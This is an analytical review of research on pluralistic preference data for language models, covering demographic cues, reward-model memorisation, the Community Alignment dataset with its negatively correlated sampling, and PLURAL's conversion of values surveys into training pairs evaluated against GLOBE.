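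where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of personal differences that demographics cannot explain. For one person, $n = 1$ and the last term can hide any improvement in the first. For 81 people, it has almost vanished. The profile is no more informative than before, but its contribution is easier to detect.

Part of the improvement may come from profiles leading the models to allow for disagreement among people, whatever the profiles contain. Without profiles, the models estimated for 37 per cent of texts that fewer than a tenth of people would be offended, when this was true of only 17 per cent. With profiles, they did so for about 26 per cent.

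In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that gave an annotator's age, race and gender with placebo prompts that gave a house number, star sign and favourite colour. They report notable effects of gender, race and age on the models' ratings, where earlier studies had found none. These effects do not show that the demographic details made the ratings more accurate. Researchers also tested demographic profiles in prompts with PLURAL and in PRISM-X, a later fine-tuning experiment.

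### Telling a model who the user is

A preference dataset stores identity as a label, but few users state their age, race and gender. A deployed model is more likely to have indirect cues, such as a name, a dialect or earlier conversations, and it may respond differently to each.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this with seven models from 2024 and 2025. They invented ten users, each defined by one gender, ethnicity or age group, and conveyed that trait to the models in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the operator's standing instructions. The other two used an earlier conversation, either a real one from PRISM or one written by a model. The models answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, legal problems and political issues, giving more than ten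 million answers in all.

The researchers compared the answers across genders, ethnicities and age groups on eight tasks, for a total of 24 comparisons for each kind of cue. A name in the standing instructions produced significant differences in one comparison, an explicit statement in the user's message in 20, and a real conversation history in nine. Another cue led to the same differences in only two of those nine.

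The direction of the difference between groups sometimes changed as well. One task used posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Given a real conversation history, the models tended to match the forum's verdict more often for Black users than for white users, but with explicit labels the pattern reversed.

A test that uses labels could thus find bias that users rarely encounter, and one that uses names could miss bias that affects them. Weeber and colleagues regard real conversation histories as the most natural cue, but they used only five for each invented user and did not control their topics, so some of the differences may come from those few conversations and have little to do with identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also tested dialect, by having a model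 rewrite prompts in African American Vernacular English. According to Weeber and colleagues, dialect and explicit labels had the strongest effects in that study.

### What a reward model picks up about its annotators

A reward model can pick up traces of its annotators even when nobody tells it who they are. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM, and doing likewise with about 770 annotators from Community Alignment. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out five times, together with everything else from the same person. Their measure of memorisation is the difference this makes:

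$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{left out}\big]$$

Here $p(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. A high value means that the reward model could reproduce the choice after seeing it but could not predict it from other people's choices.

In PRISM, memorisation was only modestly related to annotators' traits and far more strongly related to which of the 21 models had written the answers. In Community Alignment, traits were the second most important group of features, mainly because of annotators who had at most finished secondary school. The reward model was much worse at predicting these annotators' choices when it had not trained on them.

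Verhoeven and colleagues found that these annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them, however, had joined in a second wave of recruitment intended to bring in less educated people. The apparent effect of education may reflect something about that wave or a real difference in preferences. Researchers cannot tell which from the data, because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely. A dataset that records when and how each person joined at least lets researchers notice the problem.

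### Finding harm without stereotyping

Whatever the cause, a reward model that serves less educated people badly is a problem, and developers could not have found it without recording education. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of models' answers to people with eating disorders, cites a similar finding that models answered factual questions less accurately when an attached user profile described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. Averages over many answers can reveal such a harm even though demographics predict individuals poorly.

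An assistant that used a user's country to decide what to tell them would often misjudge their views. Suppose it assumed that everyone from the first invented country scores above 55 on the duty to take in a parent, and that everyone from the second scores below 55. It would be wrong about 40 per cent of people. The errors would fall on those who disagree with most of their compatriots, and asking the user would avoid many of these errors.

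A model with no information about a user falls back on the preferences of whoever dominated its training data, so ignoring identity also means guessing from a group. This is a good reason to start from a country's average when nothing better is available, provided the model drops it as soon as the user says something more specific. It is a weaker reason to let a model reason about how a member of a group must feel. When Wang and colleagues tested whether models could tell that a group would react to a particular text differently from its usual tendency, the best method got the direction right less than four percentage points more often than chance. They warn that the models' written reasoning may itself reproduce stereotypes.

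Combining traits might predict a person's preferences better than using each trait separately. Suppose young women and older men average 70 on the question about parents, while older women and young men average 50. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average 60, as do young and old people, so neither trait alone predicts the answer. A regression that adds up separate effects for each trait, like the one for PRISM's topics, would miss this pattern. But Weeber and colleagues left combinations out because of the computing required, since their three genders, four ethnicities and three age groups would have made 36 invented users instead of ten. Dividing a sample of real people this way would also leave few in each group, as happens with PLURAL's 24 cells.

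Another option is to let people describe themselves. PRISM asked participants to state their ethnicity and religion in their own words, write a few lines about their values, and say how a model should behave. Some wanted a model that sounds human and others wanted one that never pretends to be human, a difference that census categories don't record.

Self-descriptions also have limits. Many participants mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy, so these traits do little to tell them apart. Participants also rated in advance how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topic, the models or the task design may explain some of the gap.

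## Which answers people are given to choose between

A dataset can record a respondent's age, country and religion without capturing what that person wants, because people can choose only between the answers they are given. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss." One user would like a reply that draws on their faith, while another would rather hear that healing takes time. If the model that supplies the candidate responses writes only secular replies, the religious user has to pick one of those, and the dataset records it as their choice.

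Recruiting more people does not solve this. Suppose that person $u$'s reward for a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = q(x,y) + a_u\, v(y)$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the quality that everyone agrees on, $v(y)$ is how religious the reply is, and $a_u$ is how much this person likes religious replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they choose reply $A$ over reply $B$ is

$$\sigma\big(q(x,A) - q(x,B) + a_u\,[v(A) - v(B)]\big)$$

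If both replies are equally secular, $v(A) = v(B)$ and $a_u$ drops out, so even a million such comparisons would not show who likes religious replies. Survey researchers have long known that the options on a questionnaire affect its results, but Zhang and colleagues argue that work on preference datasets has largely overlooked the problem.

### Two dimensions of values

To find out how much human disagreement the usual candidate responses leave out, the researchers classified both people's choices and models' answers along two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel had found that these dimensions accounted for much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey.

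One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values place less weight on these and more on reason and individual autonomy. For the user whose mother can no longer live alone, the response that opened with what children owe their parents is the more traditional one.

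The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values emphasise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust, low tolerance and a relatively ethnocentric outlook. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

Inglehart and Welzel derived these dimensions from questions about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, which people may not think about when they ask a chat model for travel tips. Zhang and colleagues therefore began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged answers that varied along these two dimensions and two others, individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles. They also wrote their own ideal answers to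 four prompts. People differed most on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

### What people chose and what models wrote

For the main survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same countries, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a funny wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with four short answers from Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three from answers the model wrote to represent different values, with one from each end of a dimension and one balanced between them. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

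A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension, excluding prompts where the person had picked the default answer. In every country, scores clustered around the balanced midpoint, with substantial numbers of people in all four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, even though the same dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Their survey is a reason to be cautious about using a country's answers to a values survey to predict what people there want from a chat model.

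The researchers then collected 20 answers to each prompt from each of 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used GPT-4o to compare every answer with the balanced answer that people had seen. On the hand-labelled answers, GPT-4o's judgements matched the labels 80 to 84 per cent of the time for the traditional dimension and 88 to 91 per cent for the survival dimension.

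In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, a uniformity the researchers call an "algorithmic monoculture". Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. French, Italian and Portuguese answers tended towards the same quadrant but varied more, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, but when asked in Hindi it emphasised that the information is free and saves time.

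The 41 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person's score is based on few choices. Of the 20 prompts a person saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. Americans picked the default answer 61 per cent of the time, which leaves five or six usable choices, or about three per dimension. Someone who chose at random among the other three answers would have a 63 per cent chance of averaging 0.5 or more on a given dimension, and a 40 per cent chance of doing so on both. If the lowest model scores lie near the midpoint, chance alone would produce a figure close to 41 per cent. Respondents probably did not choose at random, but the figure cannot show how many people hold values that the models neglect.

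People also chose the default answer, the kind that models already give, more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance with four options. It received 61 per cent of choices in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default was usually a second secular-rational or self-expression option, which skewed the options towards those values. When they included the choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, although a sizeable minority in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the traditional dimension stayed balanced. People may also have preferred the default for reasons unrelated to values, such as clearer writing.

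Better evidence for the argument comes from the models' answers alone. Preference datasets seldom show people more than four candidate responses, so the researchers checked how often a set of four answers from the same model contained each value. Averaged across the models, 15 per cent of sets had at least one traditional answer and 30 per cent had at least one survival answer. (Elsewhere they say that 60 to 80 per cent of sets had none, whereas these averages imply 85 and 70 per cent.) If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one in four is

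$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

which equals 15 per cent when $p$ is about 4 per cent. At that rate, a respondent would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a traditional one.

Developers usually vary a model's answers by raising its temperature setting, which makes its choice of each next word more random. The researchers tried several temperatures and found no steady relationship between the setting and the range of values in the answers. A model can vary its wording while giving the same advice. In a 2025 study of 26,000 open-ended user prompts, Jiang and colleagues found that different models often wrote very similar answers, so mixing models may not help much either.

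### Writing the answers together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which means generating the candidate responses together so that each makes similar ones less likely. In ordinary sampling, the model writes each answer without seeing the others, and the probability of a set of four is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_4 \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. If the most likely answer is secular, all four will usually be secular. The alternative is to have the model write all four in one go, with an instruction $s$ to make them differ:

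$$P(y_1,\dots,y_4 \mid x, s) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} \pi(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

When one instruction asks for all four answers, each answer after the first depends on those before it. The instruction can be very simple. The researchers used "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a line about formatting.

The instruction raised the proportion of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent. It mentions neither dimension, so the models were evidently already able to express these values but did not do so by default.

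One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Under ordinary sampling, all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down as valuable in itself. The contrast between working and resting does not correspond neatly to either Inglehart–Welzel dimension, which suggests that the method also produces differences the researchers did not measure.

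### What a model can learn from each set

The researchers then tested whether more varied candidate responses improve what a model learns. They took 6,071 opening messages from PRISM, set aside 608 for testing, and paired them with three sets of candidate responses:

- four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, sampled separately
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- four answers per prompt that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together

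The experiment used choices made by a GPT-4o judge instead of human preferences. The judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value, acting as a respondent who cared only about that value. The researchers did this separately for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values.

They tried four ways of teaching these preferences to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The simplest put ten prompts and their chosen answers into the model's instructions. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, and the third followed this with DPO. The fourth, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. Here, the score depended on how the judge compared each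 answer with one from the dataset.

The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means that training made no difference to the target value. These are the results for DPO, with the smaller model first in each cell:

| Target value | One model, sampled separately | PRISM's 21 models | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
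| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results of fine-tuning as a rise in win rate from close to chance to around 70 to 90 per cent. That is a fair description for traditional and survival values, which the usual answers rarely express. For secular-rational values, the three fine-tuning methods reached only 55 to 70 per cent, perhaps because the original models were already so secular that they had little room to move. PRISM's original answers also helped, raising the win rate for survival values to between 60 and 65 per cent. In one case, where the smaller model had only examples in its instructions and survival values as its target, it did worse with answers written together (43 per cent) than with PRISM's (49 per cent).

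The GRPO comparison is less controlled than the others. Models trained on the ordinary sets tended to break down, refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger penalty to keep them closer to the original model. This may have contributed to their low win rates. The DPO runs used the same penalty for all three sets, so the figures in the table are not affected by this difference.

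### The dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment. They published a first version in July 2025, recruited more people that autumn and released the combined data with a revised paper in February 2026. The combined dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each comparison is one choice among four responses. It ranks the chosen response above the other three, so developers can extract about 700,000 pairs from the dataset for training. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, counted the same way.

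Annotators started with prompts that Llama 3.3 70B had generated and professionals had translated, then wrote their own, which could be about anything important to them, including religion and politics. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. In the first turn, three of the four responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the other was the model's default answer. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers more data for learning one person's preferences.

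At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement directly, which PRISM seldom allows. They cannot measure it precisely, because an even split among ten people has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. These prompts are also less divisive than the others. Llama generated them under instructions to avoid politics, health and human rights, so most of the material on contested subjects comes from prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

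For 44 per cent of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in writing. An explanation can show whether someone picked a religious reply for its religious content or for its warmth. The task instructions were in English, and the explanations had to be in English so that auditors could check them. Even the Hindi comparisons therefore come from people who know some English.

### How much the experiments prove

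The same model labelled the training data and scored the results, which looks circular. Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge need not be right about what counts as traditional, because a good dataset should enable a model to learn whatever the judge rewards, and the ordinary datasets did not. This defence holds for the cases where training failed. If four answers are equally traditional, even a good judge's pick is arbitrary, and a model learns nothing from training on it.

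The win rates of 80 per cent show how well a model can learn from a judge that applied one value consistently to every prompt. They are weaker evidence of how well it would learn from people, who also care about length, tone and accuracy, and may want religion in a reply about grief but not in one about gardening. The experiments did not use the choices that people made in Community Alignment, so they do not show how well a model would learn from those.

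The experiment used the judge's ratings instead of the participants' and tested only whether the answers differed on two dimensions. The participants' ratings in PRISM may still contain useful information about other preferences, such as those about length or tone.

The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions do not cover all human values. They consider this a minor problem for their negative result, since a dataset that misses two such broad and well-known dimensions has probably missed others. They concede that their positive result is weaker, because they have not measured whether the method helps with other kinds of preference. Examples such as the one about procrastination are encouraging but do not establish that it does. The researchers do not recommend deploying models optimised for any one of these values. They aimed to test whether a dataset allows a model to learn them.

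When a model is told to write differing answers, it may also exaggerate how people disagree. An instruction to represent "diverse values" lets the model decide what the alternatives sound like. In Llama's set for the procrastinating user, one answer began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like a caricature than an assistant. For Community Alignment, the researchers told the model to leave out openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective", but an answer can still be a stereotype without them. If the only religious reply to a grieving user is a string of clichés, a religious annotator may well reject it and be recorded as preferring secular replies, an error the method was supposed to prevent.

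Each opening set has one default answer and three contrasting ones. If annotators mostly choose the default, the contrasts may matter less to them than the range of options implies. This check is partial, and it isn't available for later turns. The survey's figures for the default, from 35 to 61 per cent, suggest that researchers should look at how often annotators chose it before they treat the spread of choices in Community Alignment as a measure of how divided people are.

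Some choices may not reflect any settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that greetings and routine factual exchanges often don't engage people's values, and that people who are unsure will still give a judgement if they have to answer. When responses have a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, people may judge them by whichever aspect catches their attention. The paper recommends filtering out generic content or asking only whether an answer is acceptable. These problems could affect Community Alignment, because many of its prompts are everyday requests that the annotators did not write. Zhang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people in their survey might have applied different criteria to prompts of their own. Researchers could look for arbitrary choices in Community Alignment by using the written explanations and the prompts with many annotators.

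Another way to avoid caricature is to use answers that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a community's preferences, draws 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities, with about four options each. These options express views that somebody held, in that person's own words. They are less suitable for training an assistant, because a comment in a discussion differs from a reply to a user. They also represent only people who post.

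### How others have used the dataset

Other researchers soon used Community Alignment to test training methods. *MixDPO* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO that accounts for how strong a preference is, and tests it on Community Alignment, PRISM, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The Anthropic data served as a relatively uniform control because they do not identify social groups.

The reward-model study by Verhoeven and colleagues found both an advantage and a drawback in taking every response from one model, as Community Alignment does. In PRISM, a reward model can learn to recognise which of the 21 models wrote an answer and favour the popular ones, which is impossible when one model wrote them all. But when the researchers looked for features that distinguished the comparisons their reward models learned easily from those they had to memorise, they found much less in Community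 Alignment than in PRISM. They think this is probably because responses from a single model differ only subtly. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that negatively correlated sampling produces clear contrasts, although the study used only English data and a small reward model, which may have missed differences in values that a person would notice. Community Alignment also records only which of the four responses an annotator chose as best, so the researchers had to use other people's choices to estimate how strongly annotators preferred one response to another.

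Agarwal and colleagues used the dataset as a baseline for PLURAL. They object that it captures people's reactions to generic assistant answers rather than the values behind those reactions, and that it covers too few non-Western countries.

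## Turning national values surveys into training data

Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell University built PLURAL by having language models write preference pairs from people's answers to an existing values survey. The survey covers 92 countries and includes people whom no preference dataset has recruited.

### Separating values from facts and habits

The survey asks whether it is a child's duty to take care of an ill parent. The answer expresses a value, a standard that a person applies across many situations, whereas a choice between two chatbot answers also depends on how they are written. A survey avoids the influence of writing style, but it doesn't show how the person would weigh the duty against, say, losing a job.

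The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the latest waves of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which agreed on a common core of questions. It covers 156,658 people, according to the catalogue page at GESIS, the German institute that archives the European data. Agarwal and colleagues call it the Integrated Values Survey, but the European Values Study uses that name for a larger collection of 450 surveys going back to 1981 (*Joint EVS/WVS Dataset 2017-2022, EVS Trend File 1981-2017, and Integrated Values Surveys*).

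The interviews were entirely face-to-face in only 13 of PLURAL's 20 countries, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as face-to-face. GESIS lists postal questionnaires for Japan and New Zealand, web questionnaires for Canada, and both web and telephone for the United States. Germany, Iceland and Malaysia mixed face-to-face interviews with other methods. In India, the interviewers worked only in Hindi, the first language of fewer than half of Indians.

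Many of the questions are not about values in the sense above. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* includes items on whether election officials are fair and how often people attend religious services. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into three categories from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, such as whether an election was rigged. Primitive beliefs are basic convictions, such as belief in God, and the researchers also put personal habits, such as religious attendance, in this category.

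The training data includes only prescriptive beliefs. Whether a country's elections are rigged is a question of fact, so a model shouldn't say they are just because most people there think so. The case for excluding religious beliefs is weaker, since they may well affect what a grieving user wants to hear.

The researchers first put related questions back together, which made 59 groups. Two of them then labelled each group independently and agreed on 47. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

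$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, 0.797, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each coder had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The reported kappa of 0.65 implies that $p_e$ was about 0.42. The coders therefore agreed well beyond chance, but they still differed on a fifth of the groups. They kept all 35 groups that either coder had called prescriptive, restored six more after discussion and discarded 18, which left 41.

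### Training on the answers themselves

Earlier researchers trained models directly on survey questions and answers. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) used 50 questions from the World Values Survey to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to give the typical answer of each of nine cultures, defined by language. The model learned to answer "Strongly agree" for Arabic and "Disagree" for English when asked whether men make better political leaders than women. The average answer from Jordan and Iraq represented all Arabic speakers, so the training data did not show that some Iraqis disagreed with the statement.

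Fifty questions are too few for fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword them. A filter was supposed to catch changes of meaning, but it passed a version of "make my parents proud" that referred to bringing "vanity" to one's parents. They report that their models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average, mostly on tests of whether a text is offensive, hateful or spam, which measure cultural values only indirectly.

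Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined this approach with newer open models. For each of ten cultures they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. They then tested every adapter on every culture's offensive-language data and computed

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cultures and $M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s test. If each culture's own adapter does best, $D$ equals 1. With Llama 3.1 8B and survey answers alone, it was 0.76, so a culture's own adapter often did worse than one trained for somewhere else. The measure has a blind spot, though. Ten identical adapters would also score 1, so a high value is no proof that the adapters differ.

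Some of the improvement from survey training had little to do with culture. Llama without instruction tuning got better at detecting offence, but its share of unusable answers also fell from 20 to 15 per cent. The instruction-tuned version got slightly worse at detecting offence, and its average score on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, fell from 45 to 43.

Adding NormAd, a collection of short scenarios about everyday social norms, raised $D$ to 0.89 for the instruction-tuned Llama and raised it slightly for two other models. Adding Wikipedia articles as well removed Llama's gain and left $D$ for the other two models below its original values. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only for NormAd.

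PLURAL turns survey answers into advice, but other projects use them differently. *Self-Alignment* (2024) puts them in the prompt as examples, with no training, and *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict how people will answer surveys.

### From one woman's answer to a training pair

One of PLURAL's Brazilian respondents is a woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The survey asks about several forms of political action, including joining unofficial strikes. Agarwal and colleagues print her profile and the finished preference pair about these strikes, but not her answer, which the pair implies was against joining.

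In the first stage, a language model received her profile, the group of related questions and her answers. It wrote five situations in which she might ask an assistant for advice. In one of them, her co-workers are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. For each situation, the model also wrote a preferred answer that fitted her survey answers and a dispreferred one that contradicted them. It was instructed to take sides and argue strongly for both positions.

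These answers were too short for a chat assistant, so in the second stage a model expanded each one without changing its position. The researchers chose the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 so that no one model's habits would dominate. The preferred answer now tells the woman to stay out of the strike, protect her job and report the dangers through official channels. The dispreferred one argues that management can't fire everyone and that working in a dangerous factory is also risky. The prompt and its two answers are together called a triplet.

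The paper reports a total of about 500,000 triplets, but five triplets per person for each of 41 question groups, across 2,000 people, would make 410,000. The training sets for single countries, which range from 17,400 to 18,884 after some filtering, also fit the lower figure better.

The model supplied much of the strike example. The woman may dislike unofficial strikes because she trusts her union, thinks they are illegal or hates confrontation, but the preferred answer appeals mainly to job security and family stability. She might also refuse to strike over pay but join a strike over accidents. The preferred answer mentions "the position you've shared", although the user in the prompt has only asked what to do. The phrase probably comes from the second-stage instruction to maintain a given position. A model trained on many such answers could learn to attribute opinions to users that they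 never expressed.

Another pair comes from an Indian man over 60 who did not finish primary school. In it, a rice farmer asks in fluent English whether he should switch to a crop that needs less water. Agarwal and colleagues generated everything in English so that differences in language wouldn't be mistaken for differences in values. That makes the countries easier to compare, but a model trained this way might not give the same advice in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' values shift between English and Hindi.

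The researchers read 50 random triplets and judged that 49 followed the respondent's answers. The failures they noticed were mostly errors of setting, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also compared the prompts written for similar respondents and found that only 3.3 per cent of 150,070 pairs were very alike. These checks show that the models followed the survey and varied their scenarios, but not whether the Brazilian woman would have picked the answer the dataset records as hers.

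### Recovering a person's country from the data

If the rewriting had erased national differences, nobody could tell from a respondent's triplets where that person lived. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 100 people from each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and summarised each person as

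$$v_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\big[e(y^{+}_{ij}) - e(y^{-}_{ij})\big]$$

where $n_i$ is the number of triplets used for person $i$, $e$ is the embedding, and $y^{+}_{ij}$ and $y^{-}_{ij}$ are the preferred and dispreferred answers in triplet $j$. The subtraction removes whatever the two answers share, such as a mention of Harare. A simple classifier guessed the country correctly for 78 per cent of people, where chance would give 20 per cent. Given the original survey answers, it was right for 89.4 per cent.

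These figures do not conflict with the finding that nationality says little about an individual's preferences. In the invented example of two countries ten points apart, one answer would identify a person's country about 60 per cent of the time. With $k$ independent questions of the same kind, the figure is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{10\sqrt{k}}{2 \times 20}\right)$$

which reaches 91 per cent for 30 questions. Many weak clues can together reveal the country even if the country is a poor guide to each separate answer.

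Stereotypes may also explain part of the 78 per cent. The writing models had access to each respondent's country, and if they put more local detail in the preferred answers than in the dispreferred ones, the subtraction would not remove that difference. A better test would have hidden the country from the writing models.

To check whether variety within each country survived the rewriting, Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of respondents before and after it. The two distributions of distances differed by only about 5 per cent of the average distance. So people in the same country did not all become alike, although the test does not show whether the same people remained far apart.

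### Training models for five countries

The researchers next fine-tuned a separate Llama 3.1 8B model with DPO for each of the five countries. They tested these models against GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership. GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* describes a survey of over 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies, scored on nine dimensions. These include power distance (how far people accept authority and status privileges), gender egalitarianism, and humane orientation, which covers kindness and generosity.

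The test prompts came from Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, who had built them to compare Chinese and American models. When asked directly about its values, ChatGPT had replied that it had none, so they posed practical dilemmas. One of them asks whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. In the PLURAL test, each model answered 100 prompts per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7. The error is

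$$\text{MAE}_{m,c} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\big|\hat{\mu}_{m,d} - \mu^{*}_{c,d}\big|$$

where $\hat{\mu}_{m,d}$ is model $m$'s average score on dimension $d$ and $\mu^{*}_{c,d}$ is country $c$'s GLOBE score.

Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from, which Agarwal and colleagues call demographic prompting, reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, and none of those reductions was statistically significant. Even putting the country's nine GLOBE scores in the prompt often didn't help. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and a stronger model might follow such instructions better. Training on Community Alignment helped somewhat in India but not in Brazil, although it supplied more pairs than PLURAL for both countries. The test favoured PLURAL,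 because its scenarios, like GLOBE's prompts, require a decision on a dilemma, and many conversations in Community Alignment don't.

To find out whether the survey answers mattered, or only the method of writing triplets, the researchers ran the same two stages on PersonaHub, a collection of invented character descriptions. They selected characters connected with India and compared the results for that country:

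| Training data | Error for India | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, PLURAL did more than twice as well as PersonaHub. Agarwal and colleagues credit the real survey answers. But the difference in topics may also explain the result, because PLURAL's scenarios come from 41 groups of questions about values, while a PersonaHub character can prompt a question about almost anything. Testing the same 41 groups with another country's answers would have separated the two explanations.

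GLOBE is an awkward target because it surveyed middle managers, who are not typical of a country that includes rice farmers. A model could represent the training survey's respondents perfectly and still fail to match GLOBE's scores. But because GLOBE is a separate survey of different people, gains on it can't come from memorising the training survey's questions. GLOBE also asked managers both how their society is and how it should be, and published separate scores for each. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which they used. The "as is" scores describe a society, and the team had removed descriptions from its own training data.

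### How much of the gain belongs to one country

The five adapted models were much more alike than the five countries. Across the nine dimensions, two countries' GLOBE profiles differ by 0.494 points on average, and two adapted models differ by 0.089. The models therefore kept about 18 per cent of the variation between countries.

These figures also put the headline results in a different light. The Indian model's remaining error of 0.943 is nearly twice the average distance between two countries. And because the error is an average of absolute differences, it obeys the triangle inequality: a model trained for another country can't be further from India than the Indian model's error plus the distance between the two models. At the average distance, that gives

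$$0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032$$

A model trained on Japanese or Brazilian answers, for example, would then cut the error for India by at least 21 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the model trained on Indian answers. This is only an estimate, because the paper does not report each pair of models separately. It suggests that at least three-quarters of the gain came from something common to all five training sets, perhaps a greater tendency to take sides, or values that the five countries share and the original Llama lacked.

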